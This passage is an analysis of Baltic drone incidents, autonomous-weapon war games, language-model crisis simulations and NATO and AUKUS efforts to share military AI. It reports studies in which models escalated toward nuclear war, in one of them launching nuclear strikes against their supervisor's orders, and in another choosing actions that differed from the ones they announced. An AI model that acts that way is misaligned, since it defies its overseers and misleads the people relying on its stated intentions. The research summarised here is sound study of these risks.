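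The worst gaps were in coverage. Lithuania's older radars could not detect low-flying objects, and Latvia's acoustic sensors had difficulty detecting small, quiet ones. Sharing data could not reveal a drone that nobody had detected. Unconnected systems did cause some trouble within Lithuania, where the air force had received new radars but had not finished connecting them to the rest (LRT's *Defence minister presses Air Force on radar gaps after drone crash* (2026)). Lithuania was also testing software to link short-range radars with interceptor drones. In August, states around the Baltic Sea proposed a joint group to exchange information about drones quickly, according to iPress.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site. NATO's wider data-sharing programme has a similar aim.

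### Political damage and Russian threats

The drones killed nobody in the Baltic states and did more political than physical damage. After the oil depot incident in Latvia, Defence Minister Sprūds lost his post, and the government collapsed within days. Reuters reported that Prime Minister Evika Siliņa dismissed Sprūds over the lack of air defences and was then forced out, while WTOP reported that Sprūds resigned and Siliņa followed because the coalition had lost its majority.

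During the May alert in Lithuania, some shelters were locked, some schools treated the alarm as a drill and an emergency app failed. On the November night, balloon sightings also closed airports to landings and disrupted about 470 passengers' plans. Estonian officials told Ukraine that they supported its right to hit targets in Russia but expected it to control its drones better. The drones helped Russia if it wanted to strain relations between Ukraine and its closest supporters, whether or not it had sent them on purpose.

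Russia also used the incidents to threaten Latvia. On 19 May its foreign intelligence service, the SVR, claimed without evidence that Ukrainian troops had already arrived in Latvia to launch drones from there, and warned that NATO membership would not protect the country from "just retribution". At the UN Security Council, Russia's ambassador repeated the accusation about launches and said that Russia would fire back. Latvia's envoy called the accusation "pure fiction", and the three Baltic presidents jointly denied it. Lithuania had already said that it would never let another country fly drones through its airspace (LRT's *Lithuania doesn’t allow Ukraine drones to use its airspace* (2026)).

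Russia could use these statements to justify an attack, since a government that has accused its neighbour of hosting launch sites can call a strike self-defence. A Baltic security official who spoke anonymously to Reuters was less alarmed, and said Russia was mainly talking to its own public and trying to hide how badly it was coping with Ukraine's drones. Russia had not carried out the threat by early December, which fits the official's reading but could also mean that NATO had deterred it.

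### Why none of the incidents led to war

The simplest reason these incidents did not escalate is that most of the identified drones belonged to Ukraine, a friendly country. Estonia did not want to fight Ukraine, and Russia had not fired the weapon. When it was unclear who had launched a weapon, governments could wait for an answer or leave the question unresolved, because nobody had died. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, praised the response as "calm, decisive and proportionate".

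That can't be the whole explanation, because the flight of about 20 Russian drones into Poland in September 2025 did not lead to war either. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and Poland requested consultations under Article 4, but the allies did not invoke Article 5. Again nobody died, and the allies could destroy the drones and strengthen their defences rather than do nothing or attack Russia. Destroying a drone kills nobody on the other side, so the other government has little to avenge. The European Parliament has recommended that members shoot down intruding Russian aircraft as well as drones. Shooting down aircraft would be riskier because they have pilots.

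Both sides also had strong reasons to avoid a war, and these did not depend on how well allied systems worked together. If the Swedish source is right, Russia was letting Ukrainian drones pass near the border rather than risk firing into NATO territory. The allies could not be sure of American help, because President Donald Trump had suggested that the United States might leave the alliance.

The record is encouraging but short. Novaya Gazeta Europe counted 24 incidents up to May 2026. Even if each had carried a 12 per cent chance of starting a war, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that all 24 ended peacefully (0.88²⁴). The true risk was probably much lower, but most of the incidents involved drones that fell in fields, which are weak evidence of what would happen if a drone hit a full school. Przewodów is the only case here with deaths on NATO soil, and a friendly country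 turned out to be responsible, so none of these cases involved deaths caused by Russia. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, worried that Russia could cause them by taking control of a Ukrainian drone and sending it somewhere it would kill people.

### Whether faster defences would remove the pause

In these cases, it helped that pilots took a few minutes to look at a drone and what lay beneath it, and that governments took hours or days to find out who was responsible. Automated defences would mainly shorten the time for pilots' checks, but the time governments took mattered most at Przewodów.

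Lithuania's plans might reduce the shorter delay. The defence minister wants to combine data from all radars and sensors and use AI to help identify whether a signal is a drone, a balloon or something else. Interceptor drones would then save time by launching automatically and flying to the target's coordinates, but a soldier would still decide whether to destroy the target or call the interceptor back. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the 30 kilometres from the Russian border to Berzgale in ten minutes, so a faster launch could mean intercepting it over a forest instead of a town.

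Faster interception could also make war less likely. A drone that falls in a field before reaching its target gives leaders less reason for anger, and better tracking would help them establish where it came from. At Przewodów, good tracking data helped officials resist the first, wrong explanation. Automation that gathers such evidence quickly gives officials more time to consider their response.

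But the soldier's role would be hard to preserve in a larger attack. LRT asked what would happen if 10 or 50 drones arrived at once. The pilots of two fighters cannot inspect 50 drones by eye, and one operator would have only seconds for each. Lithuania might then let the system fire by itself. The software would have to tell drones from balloons and crewed aircraft, and take account of the people on the ground. Human pilots held their fire near Kaunas because of the people below.

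Interceptors could also go astray, because they would operate where Russia is spoofing satellite signals. An interceptor that navigated by those signals could be misled in the same way as the drone it was chasing. The 20 May drone crossed between Latvia, Belarus and Lithuania, so a pursuer with a false position might follow it over the border and crash in Belarus. An uncrewed interceptor would do little damage, but Russia has already accused the Baltic states of helping to attack Russian territory. Interceptors would avoid most of this risk if they also checked their position by a method other than satellite navigation and turned back when the two disagreed.

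The greater danger would come from automating the response to an attack. Kunertova recommends that NATO agree in advance on what should trigger a response and give commanders authority to act when time is short, to avoid both paralysis and escalation. This is sensible for interceptions over allied territory, but for strikes on Russia it would remove the hours of delay that let governments discover, in November 2022, that their first explanation was wrong. On the evening of 15 November, two people were dead, the debris was Russian-made and a senior American intelligence official was blaming Russia. That evidence might well have triggered a rule that ordered retaliation for a deadly Russian strike on NATO soil.

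## War games with autonomous weapons and AI advisers

When drones strayed over the Baltic states, people decided whether to fire, and governments had time to find out what had happened. War games let researchers study crises in which machines make some of those decisions. In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, published the results of a game in which people fought with imaginary autonomous weapons. Since 2024 several teams have had language models play national leaders to see what an AI system might advise a government to do in a crisis.

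### RAND's game in East Asia

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game set in a future where China is the strongest power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to hold it in check. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. In a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, Yuna Wong says the team wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

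The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published an account of the main moves in December 2020.

| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| China declares that it will impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
| The United States and Japan hold a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. | China only watches |
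| China's AI sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
| China begins unrestricted submarine operations and uses AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| The United States and Japan send anti-submarine forces. | China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft |
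| The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine. | The first deaths |
| China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets. | Damage and casualties; the fleets withdraw and China declares victory |

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

Neither side had predicted this outcome. The blockade by one destroyer was a limited step, but the Americans could not work out its purpose. China then attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft, which may have seemed a safe way to increase the pressure. The response killed a submarine's crew. "The first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature," Wong recalls.

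RAND's explanation is based on who made the decisions and who was in physical danger. China left many decisions to AI, which made its actions hard to predict, but it still had crews on its vessels, which made its losses hard to accept. The United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge and exposed machines to the danger. This made them slower to escalate, but it also let China choose when the conflict would escalate.

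RAND lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's findings. However, the foundation's account describes no exchange too fast for people to stop. The United States and Japan sank the submarine after concluding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which people seem to have had time to decide. On this account, the machines' puzzling behaviour and the low stakes of attacking uncrewed targets did more harm than speed.

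The case against machine speed therefore rests more on argument than on evidence from this game. Burgess Laird, who also worked on the report, argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state that expects to lose within minutes may strike first, and that fighting may move faster than leaders can exchange messages. Some analysts call the escalation they fear a "flash war", according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. Laird also describes a danger that doesn't depend on speed. If one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, a weapon programmed to exploit every opening may treat the lull as a chance to attack.

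Laird also imagines NATO using swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force from the Baltic region. NATO would see this as an ordinary step in a conventional war. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same radars and command posts as its air defences, so Russia might think NATO was trying to disarm it, and might use nuclear weapons while it still could. This would be inadvertent escalation. Better interoperability among the allies might make it more likely, because the attack would be more effective and therefore more frightening.

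### How allied forces figured in the game

The United States and Japan acted as one side in all the moves that the foundation describes, and South Korea does not appear in them. The game therefore did not test what happens when allies' systems fail to work together. It is relevant only to escalation, the last step of the claim, and two fleets whose systems worked together perfectly could also have sunk the submarine.

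The alliance mattered more to the signals that each side sent. RAND found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, as the United States and Japan did during their exercise. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) explains that a weapon on automatic will fire if an enemy crosses a set line, so the enemy cannot hope that a nervous commander will hold back. This works best if the weapon behaves predictably and the enemy knows about the setting. The threat is a bluff if the weapon is unreliable, and an enemy that has not understood where the line is may cross it.

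China watched the exercise and then put pressure on Japan elsewhere. The autonomous setting may have deterred an attack on the ships, or it may have made no difference.

Allies would also have to send such a signal together. Suppose Japan let its ships fire automatically while the United States required an officer's approval. A Chinese captain who had learned how one fleet behaved might then misjudge the other. RAND's game did not test this, but such a difference between allies could plausibly cause inadvertent escalation.

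Uncrewed forces may also be less convincing as a promise to defend an ally. Sacks cites the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who compared troops stationed abroad to a plate-glass window that an attacker has to break, which draws the country that sent them into the conflict. The United States sent a brigade to West Berlin in 1961 for this reason. Destroying drones kills nobody, so an attacker might expect a weaker response. RAND likewise concluded that crewed systems may deter better, although it found that replacing them with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment.

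RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. One game can show that a path to war is possible but not how likely it is, since another Chinese team might have given up after the first blockade. A game may also produce moves that nobody had thought of, which Wong considers a main benefit of gaming. Because the weapons were imaginary, the game is better evidence of how people react to autonomous systems than of how those systems would behave.

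### Eight nations run by language models

Language models let researchers simulate the same crisis hundreds of times. Several later studies build on a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers tested five models in a world of eight nations, each with its own identity and history. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack and lasted 14 simulated days. The model playing each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. The researchers scored how far the nations escalated over time to compare models and starting conditions.

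All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that arms races developed even from the neutral start. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that most of the models occasionally chose a violent or nuclear attack, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. Such rare choices matter most in an AI adviser, because a government could use the adviser for months and see only sensible advice.

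The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now obsolete. Fujimoto and Benz also summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar problems in 12 newer models. In that study's simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Rivera's experiment did not show whether people would have done better. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Kenneth Payne of King's College London writes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that the models also failed to distinguish meaningfully between different kinds of opponent.

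The same year, Shrivastava and colleagues measured how consistent models' advice was. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that in earlier work of this kind, rewording a crisis prompt or running it again changed the decisions. Models choose their words partly at random, so one answer may not reflect what a model usually recommends.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had AI models lead rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale that reached 1,000,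 but the models saw only written descriptions of them.

Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows how often each model reached a given level or higher.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1, by choice |
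| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 2, both after simulated accidents |

Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland. The first column may overstate the actual use of tactical weapons. Payne's scale places a threat of strategic strikes above tactical use, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would count in both columns.

Across the 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. When models backed down, they only reduced the violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield.

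The simulated accidents are the part of the experiment most relevant to the fear that a local error could turn into a wider war. With a small probability, the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with such an accident, but the model had already chosen actions that scored 725 and 950. An accident was enough to cause all-out war because the crisis was already near the top of the escalation scale. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they fit the Baltic experience, in which governments still had room to hold back after accidents that happened outside a direct war between Russia and NATO.

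Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest scores was 175, the level of nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with one, the median was 900, and it won six of eight. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because games with deadlines also had different storylines. The deadline limited the number of turns rather than the time a model had to think, so the result is evidence about the pressure of running out of time, but little evidence about decisions at machine speed.

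Models also misread each other. Once a crisis reached the nuclear levels, Claude usually did more than it had announced. Its written reasoning described this as deliberate, but GPT-5.2 attributed it to poor self-control. A government could make the opposite mistake by taking an ally's malfunction for a deliberate attack.

### Whether the models or the games cause the escalation

League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The countries held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute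 on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear war.

They suspect that the goals in a game cause more of the escalation than the models do. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game also let models write their own moves, whereas Payne's had them choose from a list. They say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately.

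If they are right, Payne's results are weaker evidence about how models would advise a real government. But a model that escalates only when it is given an objective could still be dangerous, because governments in a crisis usually have goals, and an official might well ask an adviser how to win a dispute.

League and Dawson also warn that repeating a game does not remove a bias shared by every copy of a model. In a set of Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation, and a thousand runs would have given a very consistent but bad answer.

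The language of a prompt can also affect a model's answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English. Its experiments showed that telling a model to reason in Japanese made it much less likely, in some cases, to advise using nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The benchmark repeats its questions, shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, which helps separate a model's usual tendency from the effect of one prompt. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that a model's answers in a safety test may not match those it gives elsewhere.

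None of these simulations has real stakes. This is a bigger limitation for RAND's game, because its human players might have been more careful with a real submarine. It matters less for the simulations of AI advice, since a language model advising a real president would have nothing at stake either.

### Advice that restrains

Some models recommend restraint much of the time. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested the advice models gave different countries on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Every model recommended cooperation to the United States, Britain, China, Russia and India more than 75 per cent of the time. In escalation scenarios with two options, no model recommended force to China, India or Russia more than half the time.

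When asked about alliances, models most often recommended balancing, which means joining others to resist a strong state. Bandwagoning, or siding with the strong state, was often their second or third choice. Balancing may help prevent a war by deterring the strong state, or it may frighten that state into acting, so it is not clearly restraint or escalation.

Models can also apply an alliance's rules carefully. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several models about the war between the United States, Israel and Iran while it was going on, including whether NATO would formally join. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that Iran had not directly attacked a NATO member, so Article 5 did not apply, and that several members would probably block the alliance from joining. GPT-5.4 likewise distinguished action by individual members from action by NATO, which could have helped an official who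 confused the two.

Restraint can also be a mistake. In Payne's games without deadlines, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would probably not respond to escalation, so they escalated safely. A consistently cautious adviser could also encourage an adversary that knew which model a government used. Comparing advisers only by how often they recommend force would not show this risk.

### If two allies' advisers read an event differently

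No published experiment appears to have had two allies consult separate AI advisers about the same event. The closest is *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models each play six roles in a dispute over Greenland, but it studies coercion inside an alliance rather than allies facing a common adversary. Researchers therefore have to infer how separate advisers would affect a coalition from how individual models behave.

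Suppose that China blockades one Japanese port with one destroyer, as in RAND's game. The American adviser calls it the start of an invasion and recommends sinking the ship. The Japanese adviser calls it a bluff and recommends waiting. Researchers have measured several things that could produce such a split:

- **The model.** In the foreign-policy benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
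- **The country.** The benchmark's models gave different advice to different countries, so allies who bought the same product might still receive different recommendations.
- **The language.** Officials in Tokyo might ask in Japanese and officials in Washington in English.
- **Chance.** A model may change its recommendation when somebody runs the same prompt again.

Chance alone could cause frequent disagreement between allies. Suppose a model recommends force in 30 per cent of runs of a particular prompt. If two allies each run that prompt once, they will get different answers 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Each might assume that the model would give the same answer every time. If both ran the prompt 20 times, each would typically see about six recommendations for force and 14 against, and would realise how uncertain the advice was.

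*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* suggests that allies' advisers would differ most in predicting what individual states will do. The models' reasoning about NATO's formal rules was fairly consistent, but their predictions diverged, partly because they gave different weight to domestic politics. Two advisers might therefore agree on what Article 5 requires but disagree on whether the adversary's leader means what he says. They might also disagree on whether a strike is lawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera's method to measure legal risk and moral harm, which would be useful to compare across allies with different rules of engagement.

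When allies' AI advisers disagree, the outcome depends on whether one ally can act alone, as it does when two classifiers disagree about a target. Suppose five allies have independent advisers, and each adviser has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly recommending retaliation for an accident. The chance that at least one government receives that advice is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). If any of the five can retaliate alone, the others may be drawn into a conflict that their own advisers advised against.

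If all five allies used one model whose mistakes were always the same for each of them, that chance would fall to 10 per cent, but no ally's adviser would object to a mistake. An alliance that decides by consensus, as NATO does, would lose much of the protection that consensus gives against bad advice.

Disagreement between allies would also send signals to their adversaries. If Washington prepared to attack while Tokyo proposed talks, China might conclude that the alliance was splitting and press harder, or it might take the proposal for a trick. Human advisers have always disagreed in this way, and ministers can telephone each other to sort it out. AI would make the problem worse mainly if it left ministers less time to talk or made each government more certain of its own interpretation.

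### Leaders who can refuse advice

These calculations concern advice, which people can reject. If each of the five governments followed a wrong recommendation only one time in ten, the chance that at least one of them retaliated would fall from 41 per cent to about 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). Human judgement would then be the main safeguard, as long as leaders did not make the same mistakes as the model at the same time. They might well do so when a crisis looks like an attack to everyone.

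How often people would refuse is uncertain. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), respondents from the United States Military Academy were less prone than the general public to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and had a more accurate view of AI. The paper presents this as early evidence that training helps, but warns that military procedures could instruct people to trust AI more than its accuracy justifies, much as the US Army taught its Patriot crews to do before 2003.

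An ally's conflicting advice could make it easier for a leader to reject an AI adviser's recommendation to attack. Suppose an American president's AI adviser recommends sinking a destroyer. If every source in Washington relies on the same model, the president has little basis for rejecting the recommendation. If Japan's AI adviser assesses that the same ship is bluffing, the president has a specific reason to ask for more evidence. The disagreement helps only if the president learns of it before the attack order goes out.

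## Shared systems as a remedy: NATO's Maven and the AUKUS trials

Allies who want to connect their military AI systems can put their information on a common platform, or keep separate systems designed to exchange data and models. NATO has bought the Maven Smart System, a platform for its headquarters, and is testing a network called the Data Backbone for forces near its eastern border. Australia, Britain and the United States, the partners in the AUKUS security pact, have tried swapping AI models between their vehicles.

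### Maven at NATO's headquarters

Maven began as an American project in 2017. Google, its first contractor, withdrew a year later after employees protested, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Palantir now makes the system. DefenseScoop reported that NATO finalised its contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025, only six months after setting out what it needed. Nine members were using Maven by then, an official at the alliance's military headquarters told Janes.

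The platform connects command and control systems, the software that headquarters use to follow their forces and issue orders. It needs a shared description of the objects in the data, called an ontology, so that staff can link a "track" from a radar system to a "vehicle" in an intelligence report when both refer to the same object. AI models can then search and summarise the combined data. The platform supports any AI model, including those from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026).

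Maven's main users are the staff of Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. The command's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, expected to start receiving the system in April or May 2026 (Rozouvan, in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). On 22 June Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, meaning it met all of the command's requirements. NATO's security board also cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network.

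Maven does not replace national systems. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the project for NATO, said a team of eight had connected 15 systems to it in less than a year. Countries can add their own tools and change the interface while relying on the same checked data, according to Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*. The data stay on NATO's servers, and the platform follows two NATO standards for attaching security labels to data (Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). A headquarters can use these labels and a record of each user's permissions to show a file to some allies and hide it from others.

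NATO has published little evidence that Maven prevents accidents. Janes reported that the alliance planned to demonstrate Maven at its annual interoperability exercise in 2025 but, for technical reasons, did not plan to test it officially alongside other systems. In the Steadfast Deterrence 2026 exercise, Maven automated parts of the script and the imaginary enemy's responses. That is useful for training, but it does not show whether Maven helps people tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

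### The Data Backbone

The British and French soldiers in Estonia who could not see each other's positions work far below the level of a NATO headquarters. The US Army's innovation laboratory in Wiesbaden, Germany, built the Data Backbone to connect units like theirs, so that one country's radar can help another's soldiers shoot down a drone. Engineers have tested it in controlled settings in Romania and Britain. Colonel Teddy Kleisner of the US Army told the Associated Press that every NATO member had agreed to back it. The US Army maintains the software, but the code is open and allies can contribute fixes.

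The idea came from Ukraine's Delta system. Major Ben Schiff, who worked on the Data Backbone after several months in Ukraine, described a day when far more Russian missiles than usual got through. Ukrainian engineers searched Delta's records and found in less than an hour that the missiles were starting to dive at a different altitude. Ukraine then moved its air defences. A single battery would have struggled to recognise this pattern from the few missiles it saw.

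In May 2026 the backbone was still in design and development. Brigadier Chris Gent, a NATO officer, said the alliance planned a test by the end of the year in which at least two members in central or eastern Europe would pass targeting data across a border (Rozouvan, in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*). In his example, a microphone picks up a drone, and software has to process the sound, pass the result to the neighbouring country and help that country respond in time. He wanted to shorten these steps and make more use of AI and autonomy. NATO aims to have a first counter-drone capability working along its eastern flank in 2027, according to Adamowski (2026), in *US Army officials want unique ‘data backbone’ to power NATO eastern defense*.

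The US Army also hopes to save companies from writing different software for each country. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that a supplier that connects its product to the backbone once could sell to allies across Europe.

### Why allies hold back data

The Data Backbone carries only unclassified data, and officials may need weeks to decide what they can declassify. Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the London think tank RUSI, said the system will be of little use in operations unless they declassify data. Britain is helping to develop the system but says it "will not declassify sensitive military information simply to share it through the network", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO’s data-sharing system faces political hurdle*. A German defence ministry spokesperson said success depends on whether each nation is willing to take part and provide data. Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo,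 who commands Estonia's forces, complained that "we always crash into the issue of national rules".

Waiting weeks for a decision to release data is too slow when a drone can reach a town in ten minutes. Officials could instead approve a whole category in advance, such as every radar track of an unidentified drone within 50 kilometres of the border. Ukraine did something similar when it declassified information about Russian positions so it could share Delta's map widely.

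This would not have kept the American drone in the Red Sea from being fired on if its mission was secret. Maven can hold classified data, but the officers who see it work at headquarters, and a soldier with an unclassified phone cannot see it. Warnings therefore have to pass from the classified system to the unclassified one, for example as an order to hold fire that gives no reason.

In November 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, said outdated security policies were holding back the alliance's AI by limiting what classified information allies can share. This account comes from Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026), which credits the publication Rapporteur. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making NATO look weak, so it is a poor source for Vandier's exact words.

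Lynch, the NATO intelligence official, had made a similar complaint in May about commercial data. Defense News reported that NATO's members share even this data through exceptions and workarounds, and that Lynch wanted new rules on use, classification, contracts and release. Secrecy is only part of the problem, because a country may have bought a satellite image under a contract that does not let it share the image with the other 31 members.

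### How the AUKUS partners swapped models

The first AUKUS trial of AI took place in Britain in April 2023, with more than 70 military, civilian and industry staff. Engineers put jointly developed AI on air and ground vehicles from the three countries and sent the vehicles on a surveillance mission (Naval Technology). They retrained models while aircraft were flying and passed models between countries, which the British defence ministry called world firsts (Breaking Defense, 2023).

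A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, plus instructions for feeding sensor data into it. To work on an ally's drone, it has to process that drone's images, run on its computer and produce labels that the rest of the system can use. If it does, Britain could equip a drone with an Australian model trained on vehicles that Britain has never photographed. Australia would have to share the model but not the pictures used to train it. This would be a direct remedy for classifiers that misidentify allied vehicles because their training data contained no examples of them.

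In late 2023 the AUKUS partners tested robotic ground vehicles under attack in South Australia. American and British vehicles carried out many missions, such as scouting a route, while the Australians used electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation against them (UK government). The trial tested whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). It helps show whether an enemy could disable allied systems, but not whether those systems would fire on each other.

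The Australian Department of Defence (2024) announced that the AUKUS partners had run algorithms from all three countries in sequence at an American-led exercise in 2024, to help detect targets and make decisions. Commodore Rachel Singleton, who led the British work, said in a UK government release that the partnership was key to keeping each nation's systems interoperable.

Running models in sequence is different from having them check each other. A sequence can be less reliable than any one of its models, even if the models work together perfectly. Suppose one country's model finds an object, a second country's labels it and a third country's proposes what to do. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time when it receives correct input, and no later step corrects an earlier mistake, all three will be right only about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³).

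The latest experiment, reported in June 2026, lasted three weeks. A shared command hub let the partners exchange mission and sensor data almost immediately, and scientists again retrained models in the field and swapped them, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). One participant said the partners still needed to improve the systems.

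The three governments appear to have published no error rates from these trials. They have shown that models can be transferred between allied vehicles, but not whether a vehicle using an ally's model makes fewer mistakes.

Retraining in the field also makes earlier safety tests less reliable, because the model in use is no longer the one testers approved. An update that helps a drone recognise an enemy truck under a new kind of net might make it worse at recognising an ally's truck. If three countries each have four models and five types of vehicle, there are 180 combinations of model and vehicle to test (12 × 15), and every retrained model creates 15 new ones. Engineers could not repeat all the test flights each day, but they could at least run every retrained model on a fixed set of pictures of allied vehicles before anyone uses it.

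### What joining the systems would improve

Without a common standard or platform, each pair of allies needs its own connection. If each of NATO's 32 members had one system, that would mean 496 connections (32 × 31 ÷ 2), and engineers would have to revise many of them whenever a country changed its software. A common standard or platform would reduce the total to 32, one for each country.

A shared record would also let allies find patterns in their own mistakes, as Ukraine did with the Russian missiles. If the allies had shared one database in 2003, an engineer could have compared Patriot's false missile tracks in Jordan with known flights, realized that the missiles did not exist and warned the units in Kuwait.

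Integration also helps smaller allies, because a country that cannot afford to develop its own models can use those on Maven. Otherwise, it may have to depend on voice reports from a neighbour, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* adds that without good access to each other's data, allies may make decisions based on old or irrelevant information.

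But the same analysis warns that AI may add to the confusion of war, and that using one approach to data and training for every purpose will probably make models fail. The danger is greatest where an error can spread quickly through many connected parts.

### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out a theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small faults combined and the operators misunderstood what was happening. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for people to pause and work out what has gone wrong. Perrow called these accidents "normal", though they may be rare,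 because they result from how the system is built.

A late message could cause this in a shared air picture even when the radars measure correctly and the software follows its rules. Suppose a Latvian helicopter is flying at 180 kilometres an hour, and one radar's report on it arrives 20 seconds late while a second radar's arrives on time. The two reported positions are a kilometre apart, so the software shows two aircraft. It attaches the friendly IFF reply to the old position and leaves the real helicopter labelled unknown.

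In a loosely coupled system, where headquarters staff have an hour, somebody will probably notice that the two tracks move together, so the error is harmless. The same error could be deadly in a tightly coupled system that automatically sends an interceptor against unknown tracks, because staff may not have time to notice it.

Most of the uses NATO has described for Maven, such as planning and organising data, leave people time to catch errors. But David also wants to link sensors to weapons across the member countries, and Gent wants to shorten that link. Those uses would couple the systems more tightly, leaving less time to catch errors. In Hawley's account of 2003, keeping the Patriot launchers on standby loosened the coupling by adding a pause before they could fire, until one order removed it.

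Adding safeguards can make the problem worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should be in charge, since unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures from the centre. Strict central procedures are particularly difficult for a coalition, because its centre has to satisfy several governments.

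Other researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run complex, fast operations with very few accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. The Gettysburg shootdown is consistent with both views, because the crew faced interacting faults in its IFF and data link and had trained little with the carrier.

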